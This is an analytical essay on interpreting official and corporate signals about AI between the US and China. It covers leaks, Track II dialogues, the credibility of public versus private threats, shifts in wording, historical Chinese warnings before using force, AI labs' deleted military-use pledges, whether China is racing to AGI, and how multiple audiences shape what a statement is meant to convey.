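A trial balloon is a proposal that an institution floats through someone else so it can drop the idea if the reaction is bad. In early May 2026, before Trump's trip to Beijing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, cited that report and Reuters' sources inside the administration as reasons to expect AI on the agenda. The leaders agreed to a dialogue at the summit, and on May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two countries needed to work together on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). These events are consistent with a trial balloon, but also with journalists finding out what officials were planning.

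Governments also use deniable channels to make offers or take positions that an official would have to defend. In 2019 a Chinese state-linked account called Taoran Notes commented on the trade war while official outlets said very little. When Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said he would probably visit Beijing, a post on the account said there was no point in coming without sincerity. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the commerce ministry said only that it had no information about a visit. Because the post wasn't an official statement, it could be blunt and the ministry could still receive Mnuchin.

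Unofficial channels also carry dissent. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist quoted by The China Project, reads early pieces in *Global Times* and similar outlets as signs of domestic pressure on the Chinese government, "with the caveat that the government is allowing this pressure to exist". Such a piece is evidence of what people are allowed to argue in public, which often goes beyond what the leadership has decided.

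According to a Tufts University report on a talk about secret diplomacy, keeping early conversations private can widen the range of deals that both sides would accept, but relying too much on secrecy invites strategic leaks, "true or false". Someone who dislikes a compromise can block it by publishing it early, or by publishing a worse one that nobody offered.

### Telling an authorized leak from an unauthorized one

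Leaders approve some leaks and not others, and a leak's form and content offer some clues about which kind it is. Authorized briefings tend to reach several outlets at about the same time, in similar words, and make leaders look good. An unauthorized leak is more likely to be a document or recording that reaches one outlet and embarrasses leaders.

How leaders react to a leak is often more informative than the leak itself. Leaders who didn't want the story out may deny particular details, invite fewer people to meetings, or look for the source. Those who did want it out tend to say that they don't comment on private discussions, and then change nothing. These are rules of thumb, and a leader who wants a leak to look unauthorized can pretend to look for the source. What officials do over the following weeks is harder to fake. If they start preparing for the leaked policy, someone senior probably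 approved of the policy, regardless of who talked to the reporter.

One office can also authorize a leak that another doesn't want. A cabinet secretary may tell an aide to brief reporters because the president hasn't agreed yet. The leak is then evidence of the secretary's position.

In China, censorship also helps show how official a statement is. Weiss notes that if a story disappears, its authors went too far. Republication by an official outlet, by contrast, suggests approval. BloombergQuint's *A Mysterious Account in China Seems to Have an Inside Track* describes how the *People's Daily* account on WeChat, a messaging app, republished a Taoran Notes post warning against hopes that China would make damaging concessions. The newspaper rarely did this, and it made the post more official.

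Anonymity can make a statement hard to interpret, even for specialists. In 2016 *People's Daily* prominently published a long essay on economic policy by "An Authoritative Person". The Hoover Institution's *“Core” Leaders, “Authoritative Persons,” and Reform Pushback* reports that the essay caused controversy among people who study Chinese leadership politics. The byline implied that the author had authority, but no named official had to answer for the essay.

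### Dialogues between people who cannot commit anyone

Track II dialogues are meetings between academics, former officials and company staff who attend in a private capacity. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run one on AI and security since October 2019. It has met 14 times, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has published three reports on AI terminology so the two can tell when they mean different things by the same word.

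Official talks have been much less frequent. The two governments held the first meeting of their AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and did not agree to a new dialogue until May 2026. Track II participants kept meeting in between, which suggests that both governments tolerated the contact.

Nothing said at a Track II meeting commits a government, and a participant's proposal is weak evidence that officials would accept it. In Sun, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, for example, a Tsinghua participant suggests that the two countries discuss AI's effects on jobs and inequality. This is evidence that the subject is safe enough for a Chinese scholar to raise, but not that Beijing wants it on the official agenda. Participants are aware of these limits, and Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast featuring several of them, includes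 a segment on whether Track II is "merely talking".

Officials can raise such a dialogue's standing by endorsing it. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* cites regular Track II contact as evidence that the two sides can work together constructively. An analyst should look for wording from a Track II report that reappears in a government text, because an institution has then adopted it.

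### Public and private threats

The older view among scholars of crisis bargaining was that publicity makes threats credible, because a leader who backs down from a public threat may suffer politically at home (an audience cost). On this view, private threats are the least credible signals.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) adds the audience of the government being threatened. That government also looks weak if it gives in to a public threat. A private threat is less credible but easier to give in to. In Kurizaki's model, a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

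Suppose a government would lose 100 if a threat were carried out and 50 if it gave in. If the threat is made privately, the government thinks there is a 60% chance that it is real, so standing firm has an expected loss of 60, and the government gives in. If the threat is made publicly, the government puts that chance at 90%, so the expected loss from standing firm rises to 90. But giving in now also brings public humiliation. If that adds 30, the loss from giving in is 80, and the government still gives in. If it adds 45, the loss is 95, and the government stands firm even though it finds the public threat more believable.

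China seems to act on similar reasoning when it makes threats. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Carter, 2021) describes how China moved troops to the Taiwan Strait in 1962 without announcing it, expecting American and Taiwanese intelligence to notice. Not announcing the move let the other side back down without losing face, and it avoided stirring up nationalist feeling that would have made Beijing's own retreat harder. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites the political scientist Anne Sartori's explanation that private threats carry some credibility because states need a reputation for meaning what they say.

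Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied this question in the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They collected more than 18,000 declassified documents. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said privately, transcripts of broadcasts and press releases recorded what they said publicly, and White House papers showed how American leaders interpreted these statements. Katagiri and Min also identified 91 hostile actions in *New York Times* coverage, mostly Soviet or East German forces stopping military convoys.

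They hand-coded about 1,900 passages for signs that the Soviets were willing to use force, then trained a statistical model on those passages to score the rest. They compared the number of threats each week with the number of White House documents that showed concern. Actions moved the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. In the April 2018 draft, one additional hostile action was associated with an eventual 12% to 15% rise in White House documents showing concern. The rise was 5% to 8% for a private threat by a senior Soviet official and 2% to 3% for a public one, though the estimate for public threats was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

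Katagiri and Min think public statements had so little effect because there were too many of them, aimed at too many different listeners. In their view, officials were overwhelmed, and a private message was easier to notice and understand. But the study finds correlations within one crisis, so something else could have caused both the threats and the worry. It also measures what the White House believed, which may not have been what the Soviets intended.

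*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, an experiment with 1,203 Americans, points the other way. Public and private threats both made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. The results may be compatible, since people in the survey read one short scenario, while the White House had thousands of Soviet broadcasts to get through.

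The Berlin result is discouraging for outsiders reading AI statements. The private messages that influenced the White House were classified, and historians read them decades later. Outsiders mostly see public statements, which had the least influence in the Berlin case. When a private message leaks, somebody has chosen to make it public, so it loses the advantages of private communication between governments. But outsiders can see many actions, and Katagiri and Min took the ones they studied from a newspaper.

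### The gap between public and private US policy in July 2026

In July 2026 Axios reported that the Trump administration was "torn" over AI. The administration publicly championed deregulation and opposed anything like "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. But officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

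The private admission ranks near the bottom in authority. Axios paraphrased it without naming the officials or saying how many there were or which departments they worked in. The president might have quietly changed his mind, some advisers might have disagreed with him, or officials might have been preparing the public for a change. Reporters would probably have heard much the same thing in each case, so the admission does little to show which is true.

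The administration's actions were better evidence. Fears about cyberattacks had already led it to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An administration fully committed to leaving AI alone would probably have done neither. The officials were describing something that had already happened, and an analyst could have reached the same conclusion from the interventions alone.

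The next steps on record were mostly about China. In September the security agencies made their distillation accusations, and the summit produced the incident channel and a plan for another round of AI dialogue in November. At home, the signed order of September 29 changed the government's name for the technology, and Trump marked it with a White House lunch for the heads of the big technology companies. None of these steps gave an agency standing power over American models.

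On this evidence, the officials' private view predicted how the administration would behave in an emergency better than its public statements did, but it was a poor predictor of what the administration would sign. A reader in July should have expected more case-by-case intervention and considered a licensing system much less likely. A signed order or law letting an agency hold back a model before release would show that the private view had become policy.

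## Comparing the wording with earlier wording

Officials tend to reuse approved sentences on sensitive subjects, because a new sentence would need its own approval. The phrases an institution normally uses on a subject are its baseline wording. An analyst who knows the baseline can notice small changes and can also tell when an alarming sentence has been in use for years.

The analyst collects the institution's past statements on the subject, in the original language if possible, and groups them by channel, because a spokesperson's answer and a signed agreement differ in wording even when the policy is the same. Phrases that recur almost word for word are the standing formula. The analyst then compares the new text with the most recent earlier statements and marks what the drafters added, dropped or softened.

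In April 2025, for example, Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" that would lead a new round of technological revolution (Chan, 2026, *Does China care about AGI?*). In September 2026, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a top Chinese official called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The "new round" phrase repeats the earlier wording, but the battleground idea does not appear there, so an analyst would search older speeches for it before deciding whether it is new.

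Documents that an institution reissues every year, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's cyberspace regulator, are the easiest to compare. In the 2025 edition, which Mint quotes, the regulator warned that "in the future" AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 edition it wrote that AI is increasingly capable of acting on people's behalf and engaging in deception, which moved some of the worry into the present. An analyst would next check whether the 2025 sentence was kept, because adding a warning means something different from replacing one.

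The collection also shows how often a phrase is left out by accident, which limits how much a missing phrase can reveal. If two of a ministry's last 24 meeting summaries lacked a usual phrase and nothing came of it, the rate is about 8% and the likelihood ratio for an omission can't exceed 12. Even if all 24 summaries contained the phrase, an accidental omission is still possible. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary omission and one imaginary inclusion, which gives a rate of 1 in 26, or about 4%, and a maximum ratio of 26.

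### Who acts, on what condition, by when, and with which verb

Suppose the hypothetical government that might accept incident notification says in March, "Countries should strengthen communication on AI risks," and in September, "The two sides will explore a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, on the basis of mutual respect."

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "Countries" | "The two sides" |
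| Verb | "Should strengthen" | "Will explore" |
| Object | "Communication on AI risks" | "A channel for reporting serious AI incidents" |
| Condition | None | "Mutual respect" |
| Deadline | None | None |

The government has changed its position, since it now names the parties and what they might build. But it has committed only to "explore" the idea and has set no date, and either side can stop whenever it feels disrespected.

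Verbs can be ranked roughly by how much they commit the speaker to. "Support" and "welcome" express an attitude and can leave the work to someone else. "Explore", "consider" and "discuss" promise an activity that may produce no result. "Commit to", "will establish" and a treaty's "shall" promise a result, so the other side can point to a failure. A condition can matter more than the verb. For example, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Fudan University, 2026) points out that Anthropic's June 2026 call for a pause in frontier AI development depended on well-resourced labs in several countries acting under the same conditions.

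### Chinese warnings before uses of force

Godwin and Miller, who ranked Chinese outlets by authority, also ranked the phrases Chinese officials use to threaten force. They list nine groups of warnings in roughly ascending order, starting with the warning that an opponent is "playing with fire", moving on to reminders that China's restraint is not weakness and that its forbearance has limits, and ending with a promise to counterattack if attacked. They note that American officials' warnings escalate similarly, from "no option has been taken off the table" to "no other option but military force".

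Their chronologies of the crises with India and Vietnam show when each kind of warning first appeared.

| Warning, mildest first | India | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| "Playing with fire" | October 6, 1962 | Did not appear |
| Restraint is not weakness | November 2, 1961 | November 7, 1978 |
| Do not turn "a deaf ear" | July 13, 1962 | November 10, 1978 |
| China's patience or forbearance has limits | September 22, 1962 | December 13, 1978 |
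| You cannot say we gave no warning | September 22, 1962 | December 25, 1978 |
| China attacks | October 20, 1962 | February 17, 1979 |

The strongest warnings came 28 days before the attack on India and 54 days before the attack on Vietnam. Godwin and Miller think the *People's Daily* editorial of December 25, 1978 showed that Beijing had already decided to use force. The milder phrases did not reliably indicate when an attack would come. Beijing told India not to mistake its restraint for weakness almost a year before attacking, but gave Vietnam the same warning little more than three months before. The warnings also did not always get stronger over time. The foreign ministry accused India of playing with fire, the mildest warning on the list, two weeks after *People's Daily* had printed one of the strongest.

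In 1978, readers had events to go on as well as wording. Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union on November 3, a week before the first sharp editorial. It launched its full invasion of Cambodia, China's ally, on the day of the December 25 editorial. From these events alone, a newspaper reader could have expected Beijing to get angrier. The wording also indicated that Beijing might respond with an attack across the border.

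The Soviet border clash of 1969 fits the pattern less well. Godwin and Miller write that Beijing's warnings escalated sharply during that crisis, but they also call it the one possible exception to their rule that China warns an opponent before risking a major war. On March 2, some 300 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. It isn't clear why, but Mao may have wanted to show that the Soviet military buildup didn't frighten him, or to prepare the way for better relations with Washington. This possible exception is also the most dangerous case on the list, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

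In 1950, Washington misjudged warnings from Chinese leaders. The People's Republic was a year old, so American officials had few earlier Chinese statements to compare them with, and Godwin and Miller call the warnings rudimentary. On September 30 Premier Zhou Enlai said publicly that the Chinese people would not "supinely tolerate" an invasion of their neighbor. Early on October 3 he told India's ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North and South Korea. He said that South Korean troops crossing it would not matter. The second message was much more specific, since it named the actor, the condition and the action.

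American officials had a precise text but discounted it, partly because they thought the messenger, Panikkar, was too sympathetic to Beijing. President Truman suspected that China was trying to sway a coming vote at the United Nations. American troops crossed the parallel within days, and on October 19 Chinese forces began crossing into Korea at night. Carter writes that the failure to recognize China's signals greatly lengthened the war and raised its cost.

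### Warnings that no war followed

An analyst who studies only wars learns what share of attacks came after a warning. To interpret a new warning, the analyst needs to know what share of warnings came before an attack, which can be a very different number.

Godwin and Miller describe nine cases in which China issued warnings. China then fought in four of them, or 44% (Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam in 1979). In the other five, it did not go to war with the country it had warned (the American war in Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 and four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004). The true share of warnings that led to war is probably lower, because the nine are prominent crises, and people have little reason to write up a dispute in which a Chinese spokesperson made a threat and the matter then faded away.

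The five cases that ended without an attack don't show that Beijing was bluffing, either, because a sincere threat that works also ends without one. In 1999 Beijing's warnings died down after President Clinton assured Jiang Zemin that American policy on Taiwan had not changed. Beijing might have acted if he had said something else.

The strongest phrases may be more informative than the 44% suggests. *People's Daily* told both India and Vietnam that they had been given fair warning, and China attacked both within two months. But these are only two cases, and in 1999 Beijing did not use force even though its warnings were the clearest and most authoritative of any crisis since the Cold War.

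China made some smaller moves without any such series of escalating warnings. It began building on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claimed, sometime in 1994, and the Philippines discovered the structures in January 1995. The warnings therefore seem to matter mainly in major disputes.

Godwin and Miller note that the same phrases carry less weight when they appear in low-level commentary. The phrases on their list come from disputes over territory and military threats, so a threat to punish American companies over AI would need to be compared with the wording used in earlier trade disputes.

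### Deleted pledges on military use

Deletions are easy to miss because nothing in the new text marks them. An analyst usually finds them by comparing saved copies of a page.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. That month the company published a rewritten policy that dropped those words but still banned using its services to develop weapons. It said the rewrite was meant to make the policy easier to read. When journalists noticed the change, a spokesperson said that some national security work fit the company's mission, and pointed to cybersecurity tools OpenAI was already working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

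In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025 and instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. According to Fudan University, the companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection AI, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

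The deletions were a sign that the two companies would do more military business, and they did. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones, and in 2025 both OpenAI and Google won Pentagon awards. But OpenAI's DARPA work had already shown that it was moving in this direction. The deletions were much weaker evidence that the companies would sign agreements covering classified networks, which came 28 months after OpenAI's change and 15 months after Google's.

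Starting from the deals also repeats the mistake of studying only wars. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle had sold cloud services to the Pentagon for years and had no such ban to delete. Two deletions followed by two deals are too few to show how often a lab that drops a pledge later does what the pledge ruled out.

Anthropic's wording was more useful because the company kept it. In July 2025, Claude became the first frontier model the government authorized for its classified networks, while Anthropic barred its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Fudan University describes these two limits as part of the company's brand, which is plausible given how often Anthropic repeated them. In early 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove them. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology.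 An analyst who had tracked which sentences Anthropic never softened would have known where the talks were likely to fail.

The May announcement allowed "lawful operational use", which makes the law the only stated limit, though individual contracts may contain others. The next step is to compare that phrase with what remains of OpenAI's ban on developing weapons.

### Is China racing to artificial general intelligence?

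Many American officials and companies describe a race with China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Judging whether China's leaders think they are in such a race depends partly on how one translates 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three translations: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". In one translation, CSET chose "general purpose AI", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI and not AI that resembles human thought.

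Johnson (2025) takes the more ambitious reading in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that local governments began writing AGI into their plans in 2020, and that the AI+ plan of August 2025, a national program to spread AI through the economy, then set national targets for it. Johnson sees frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as parts of one strategy.

Chan thinks Beijing isn't focused on AGI. The 2017 national AI plan mentions the term once, in passing, and the AI+ initiative doesn't refer to it directly. Xi didn't use it at the Politburo's AI session in April 2025 either. The headline of the official account, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". The Politburo did use the term in 2023, but a *People's Daily* article then explained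 it as the opposite of specialized AI, which can do only one kind of task.

That explanation helps Chan less than it first appears to, because the same article gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes it as able to generalize the way people do. *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, defined general AI as having "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Both definitions are more ambitious than "general-purpose", so a careful translator could defend either reading.

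The phrase can mean different things depending on who uses it. Company founders often mean AGI in the American sense. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng used the English letters in 2024 when he said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, used them in a speech about human-level systems that would later improve themselves. City officials in Beijing used the Chinese phrase in 2023 almost interchangeably with plain "AI".

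At least some military thinkers use it in the founders' sense. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), published in the army's newspaper, Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese phrase once and then use the English acronym. They ask whether people could control such systems, and whether AGI would give an advantage to whoever struck first. Hu is a former major general who designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. But the article was signed and ran on page 7, and its English translator found no visible follow-up. The translator also rightly criticizes Johnson for relying on the Chinese phrase without dealing with its ambiguity. The phrase would appear in industrial plans under either reading, so counting its appearances can't show which reading is right.

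### The evidence from 2026

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the sentence that contains the disputed phrase. In the Chinese text, the planners "encourage" innovation in areas such as AI agents and robotics, and "explore" paths toward general AI. "Explore" is the weaker verb, and it comes with no date, whereas Beijing's adoption goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030.

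In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The cyberspace regulator had already warned of sudden leaps in intelligence in 2025, but the *Qiushi* warning was stronger because of the outlet and the reference to human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may treat it as the journal's own view.

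Chan also proposes checking Beijing's conduct. A government racing to build AGI would probably import as many advanced American chips as it could, take over private data centers to pool their computing power, and stop its companies from giving their best models away. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. The finding on open models now looks less secure. Chinese lab leaders at the World AI Conference in the summer of 2026 reported no pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

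Both readings predict heavy spending, so the spending totals alone can't show which is right. The Greek news site Enikos, summarizing a *New York Times* report, cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, while private funding for AI in the United States reached $285 billion in 2025 alone. But the comparison leaves out private Chinese money and the hundreds of billions of dollars that the Chinese government and state banks pledged in 2025. The totals also don't separate spending on training frontier models from spending on robots, chips and hospitals, and only that breakdown would distinguish the two readings.

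On this evidence, China's leaders most likely want to catch up with American models and spread AI through the economy, without a state-run sprint toward AGI. They also take runaway AI seriously enough to let the party's journal warn about it. But this evidence doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit on training frontier models. VandeHei puts Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, and a government that is behind has good reason to refuse a freeze, whatever it thinks of AGI. A future plan that replaced "explore" with "achieve" and added a date would be strong evidence for Johnson's reading, especially if Beijing also began closing its models or taking over private data centers.

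## Working out whom a statement is for

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei had also written that he wanted a wider American lead over China, and *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, likened the plan to a club that had settled its rules before saying who could join. Within a week, four chatbot subscribers had cited the essay in a lawsuit.

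A lab's public statement usually has several audiences, and the lab wants something different from each.

| Audience | What it can do | What a lab would like it to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | Match a slowdown or exploit it | The lab will keep its side of a deal |
| Legislators | Pass, amend or drop a bill | Strict rules would do great harm |
| Voters | Press legislators to act | AI will make their lives better |
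| Investors | Buy or sell shares | Growth will continue |
| Staff | Stay or leave | The company takes safety seriously |
| Courts | Award damages | The company disclosed its risks and made no deals with rivals |

The venue, the language and what the writer explains help narrow down the likely audience. An essay that defines "language model" in its first paragraph isn't for engineers. One passage can also have a different audience from the rest, as Amodei's remarks about China probably did.

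### How a second audience changes what is believable

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender with two listeners, whereas Crawford and Sobel's earlier model of cheap talk had one. The sender knows which of two situations is true, and each listener chooses between two actions. As in the earlier model, nobody punishes lies.

Suppose a lab knows whether its next model will be ready on time. If the model is late, the lab can claim it is on time. Investors who believe the claim pay more for shares, which is worth 2 to the lab. If regulators believe it, they schedule their safety review for next month, and the lab is worse off by 3 because it has no finished model to show them. If the model really is on time, the lab gains nothing by pretending to be late.

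Suppose a lab is behind schedule and would gain 2 units if investors believed it was on time. In a private meeting, it would claim to be on time. Investors know this, so they learn nothing from the claim. If the lab told the same lie in public, it would gain 2 units but lose 3, so it does better to admit the delay. Investors can therefore believe a lab that says publicly that it is on time.

If the lie gains the lab 4 with investors and loses it 3 with regulators, telling it in public still leaves the lab 1 better off. A late lab then lies, and neither audience learns anything. In a private meeting, the regulators would have heard the truth, because lying would have lost the lab 3 and gained it nothing.

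To test a public statement, the analyst adds up what the speaker would gain or lose with every audience from each possible lie. If no lie would bring a net gain, the statement is believable. A lab that would be honest with each of two audiences in private would also be honest with both in public, but a lab that is honest in public might lie to either audience in private.

For example, a lab may want lawmakers to think that a proposed rule would ruin it and investors to think that the rule is harmless, whatever the truth. Neither group should believe what the lab tells them in private. But if the lab has to tell both the same thing, a lie that helps it with one group might hurt it more with the other, because lawmakers pass rules they think are harmless and investors sell shares in companies they think are doomed. The lab then does better to tell the truth, so its estimate of what the rule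 would cost is more credible in a hearing that investors are watching than in a lobbyist's memo.

Publicity can also ruin a negotiation. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, only "vacuous posturing" might remain. That fits the Berlin crisis, in which private Soviet statements seem to have influenced the White House more than public ones.

A sender may also prefer to tell neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Suppose each will stay only if their chance of getting it is at least 40%. If the boss says nothing, both put their chances at 50% and stay, but once the boss names the winner, the loser leaves. A lab that needs both cautious researchers and impatient investors has a similar reason to be vague about how far it would slow down.

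The model has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed what the sender communicated to the first. Outside the laboratory, the analyst has to guess the stakes, and the direction of an audience's influence is usually easier to judge than its strength.

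Interpreting an AI company's warnings depends partly on guessing whether it wants regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. If warnings impress investors but also bring regulation that Anthropic doesn't want, they hurt the company in one way and deserve some credence. If Anthropic would welcome the regulation, perhaps because it would bind rivals too, the warnings may please both investors and regulators, and making them in public gives the company no extra reason to be honest.

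### Leaders who negotiate at home and abroad

A leader who negotiates with another government also has to negotiate with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home, and any deal has to be acceptable both abroad and at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. His term "win-set" means all the deals that people at home would accept in a simple yes-or-no vote.

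Suppose two governments are negotiating how quickly each must report a serious AI incident. The first one's legislature would accept any deadline up to 72 hours, and the second one's would accept any deadline of 24 hours or more, so any deadline from 24 to 72 hours would work. If the second government convinces the first that its own legislature would reject anything under 60 hours, only the longer deadlines it prefers, from 60 to 72 hours, remain. But if it convinces the first that the minimum is 96 hours, the talks collapse even though a deal was possible.

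Negotiators therefore have good reason to complain about their legislatures. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". Constrained and unconstrained negotiators both say it, so the complaint alone is almost no evidence that a negotiator is constrained.

A limit that the other side can check is much better evidence. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The Constitution requires a two-thirds vote, and Panama could follow what senators were saying.

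Leaders can also pretend to be reluctant. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of national output. He publicly resisted to the end, but he privately favored the policy and might not have got it past his finance ministry and coalition partners without foreign pressure. An analyst who believed Schmidt's public statements would have overestimated the minimum he would accept. American negotiators also occasionally invited other governments to press the United States harder on its oil imports.

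Putnam also distinguishes leaders who break promises on purpose from those who break them because they can't win approval at home. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could cut its budget deficit, however well-intentioned the president was. An analyst therefore needs separate probabilities for whether a government wants a deal and whether it could deliver one.

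Companies also have to negotiate internally, with directors, shareholders and staff, and their filings can show who has the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports from the company's prospectus that a single special share gives the founders, voting together, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. If Anthropic's negotiators said that shareholders would never allow a slowdown, the claim would be weak, because the founders can outvote everyone else. A claim that researchers would quit would be harder to dismiss.

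### Tough talk for a Chinese public

China's leaders worry about public anger even though they don't need to win elections. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that Beijing's decision to allow or stifle nationalist protests is informative, because such protests are risky for the government and hard to repress. When Beijing wants flexibility, it tends to prevent them. In July 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea. According to Weiss (2016), in *Here’s what China’s people really think about the South China Sea*, police reportedly stood outside the Philippine embassy in Beijing that week, and no protests took place.

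Between October 2015 and March 2016, Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two national survey experiments on Chinese internet users. One described a hypothetical dispute, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. Weiss and Dafoe then measured how much respondents approved of the government's handling of China's territorial and maritime disputes.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) reports that respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not act on. Approval also rose when the government justified its restraint by pointing to future success, or when it recalled past injustices by foreign powers.

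Li and Chen (2018) found the same penalty for empty threats in experiments on 5,375 Chinese adults, and traced it to concern about China's international reputation. They also found a penalty for broken commitments, so a Chinese leader who publicly promised to report AI incidents and then didn't might lose approval at home.

These results suggest that analysts should treat vague and explicit threats differently. Beijing can warn that Washington will "bear the consequences" and gain approval whether or not it means to act, so the warning hardly changes the probability that it will. Naming a specific action is riskier for a leader who doesn't intend to take it. Suppose a government that would act has a 40% chance of making an explicit threat, and one that wouldn't has a 10% chance. If the probability of action was 20% beforehand, the threat raises it to 50%. In AI disputes, a promise of "countermeasures"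 counts as bluster until the government names them.

State media may also show early signs that Beijing is about to back down. If newspapers that have been demanding action begin to praise patience and long-term strength, officials may be preparing the public for restraint, since the experiments suggest that such arguments work.

Weiss's 2016 article adds figures on public expectations before the ruling. Asked about a hypothetical arbitration of China's territorial disputes, roughly 60% of respondents expected a total or partial victory, 20% an even compromise and 20% a loss. Support for the government also dipped after each of two American naval patrols in the South China Sea, in October 2015 and January 2016, which state media had denounced. It is harder to persuade people to accept a compromise when they expect to win, and Beijing had helped create that expectation.

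The respondents were internet users answering questions about islands, which most people care about more than chip export rules. A dip in approval in a survey also doesn't show that public disapproval would deter the Politburo. And a threat can be meant for home and foreign audiences at once, so evidence that it pleased nationalists doesn't show that Beijing had no message for Washington. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* criticizes analysts who treat the two audiences as competing explanations.

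### What securities law does to a lab's words

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing misstates or omits important facts, and they generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The prospectus is therefore written both for investors who might buy the shares and for investors who might later sue.

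Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on October 26, 2026, lists 93 pages of risks. The length reveals little, because long lists are common, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

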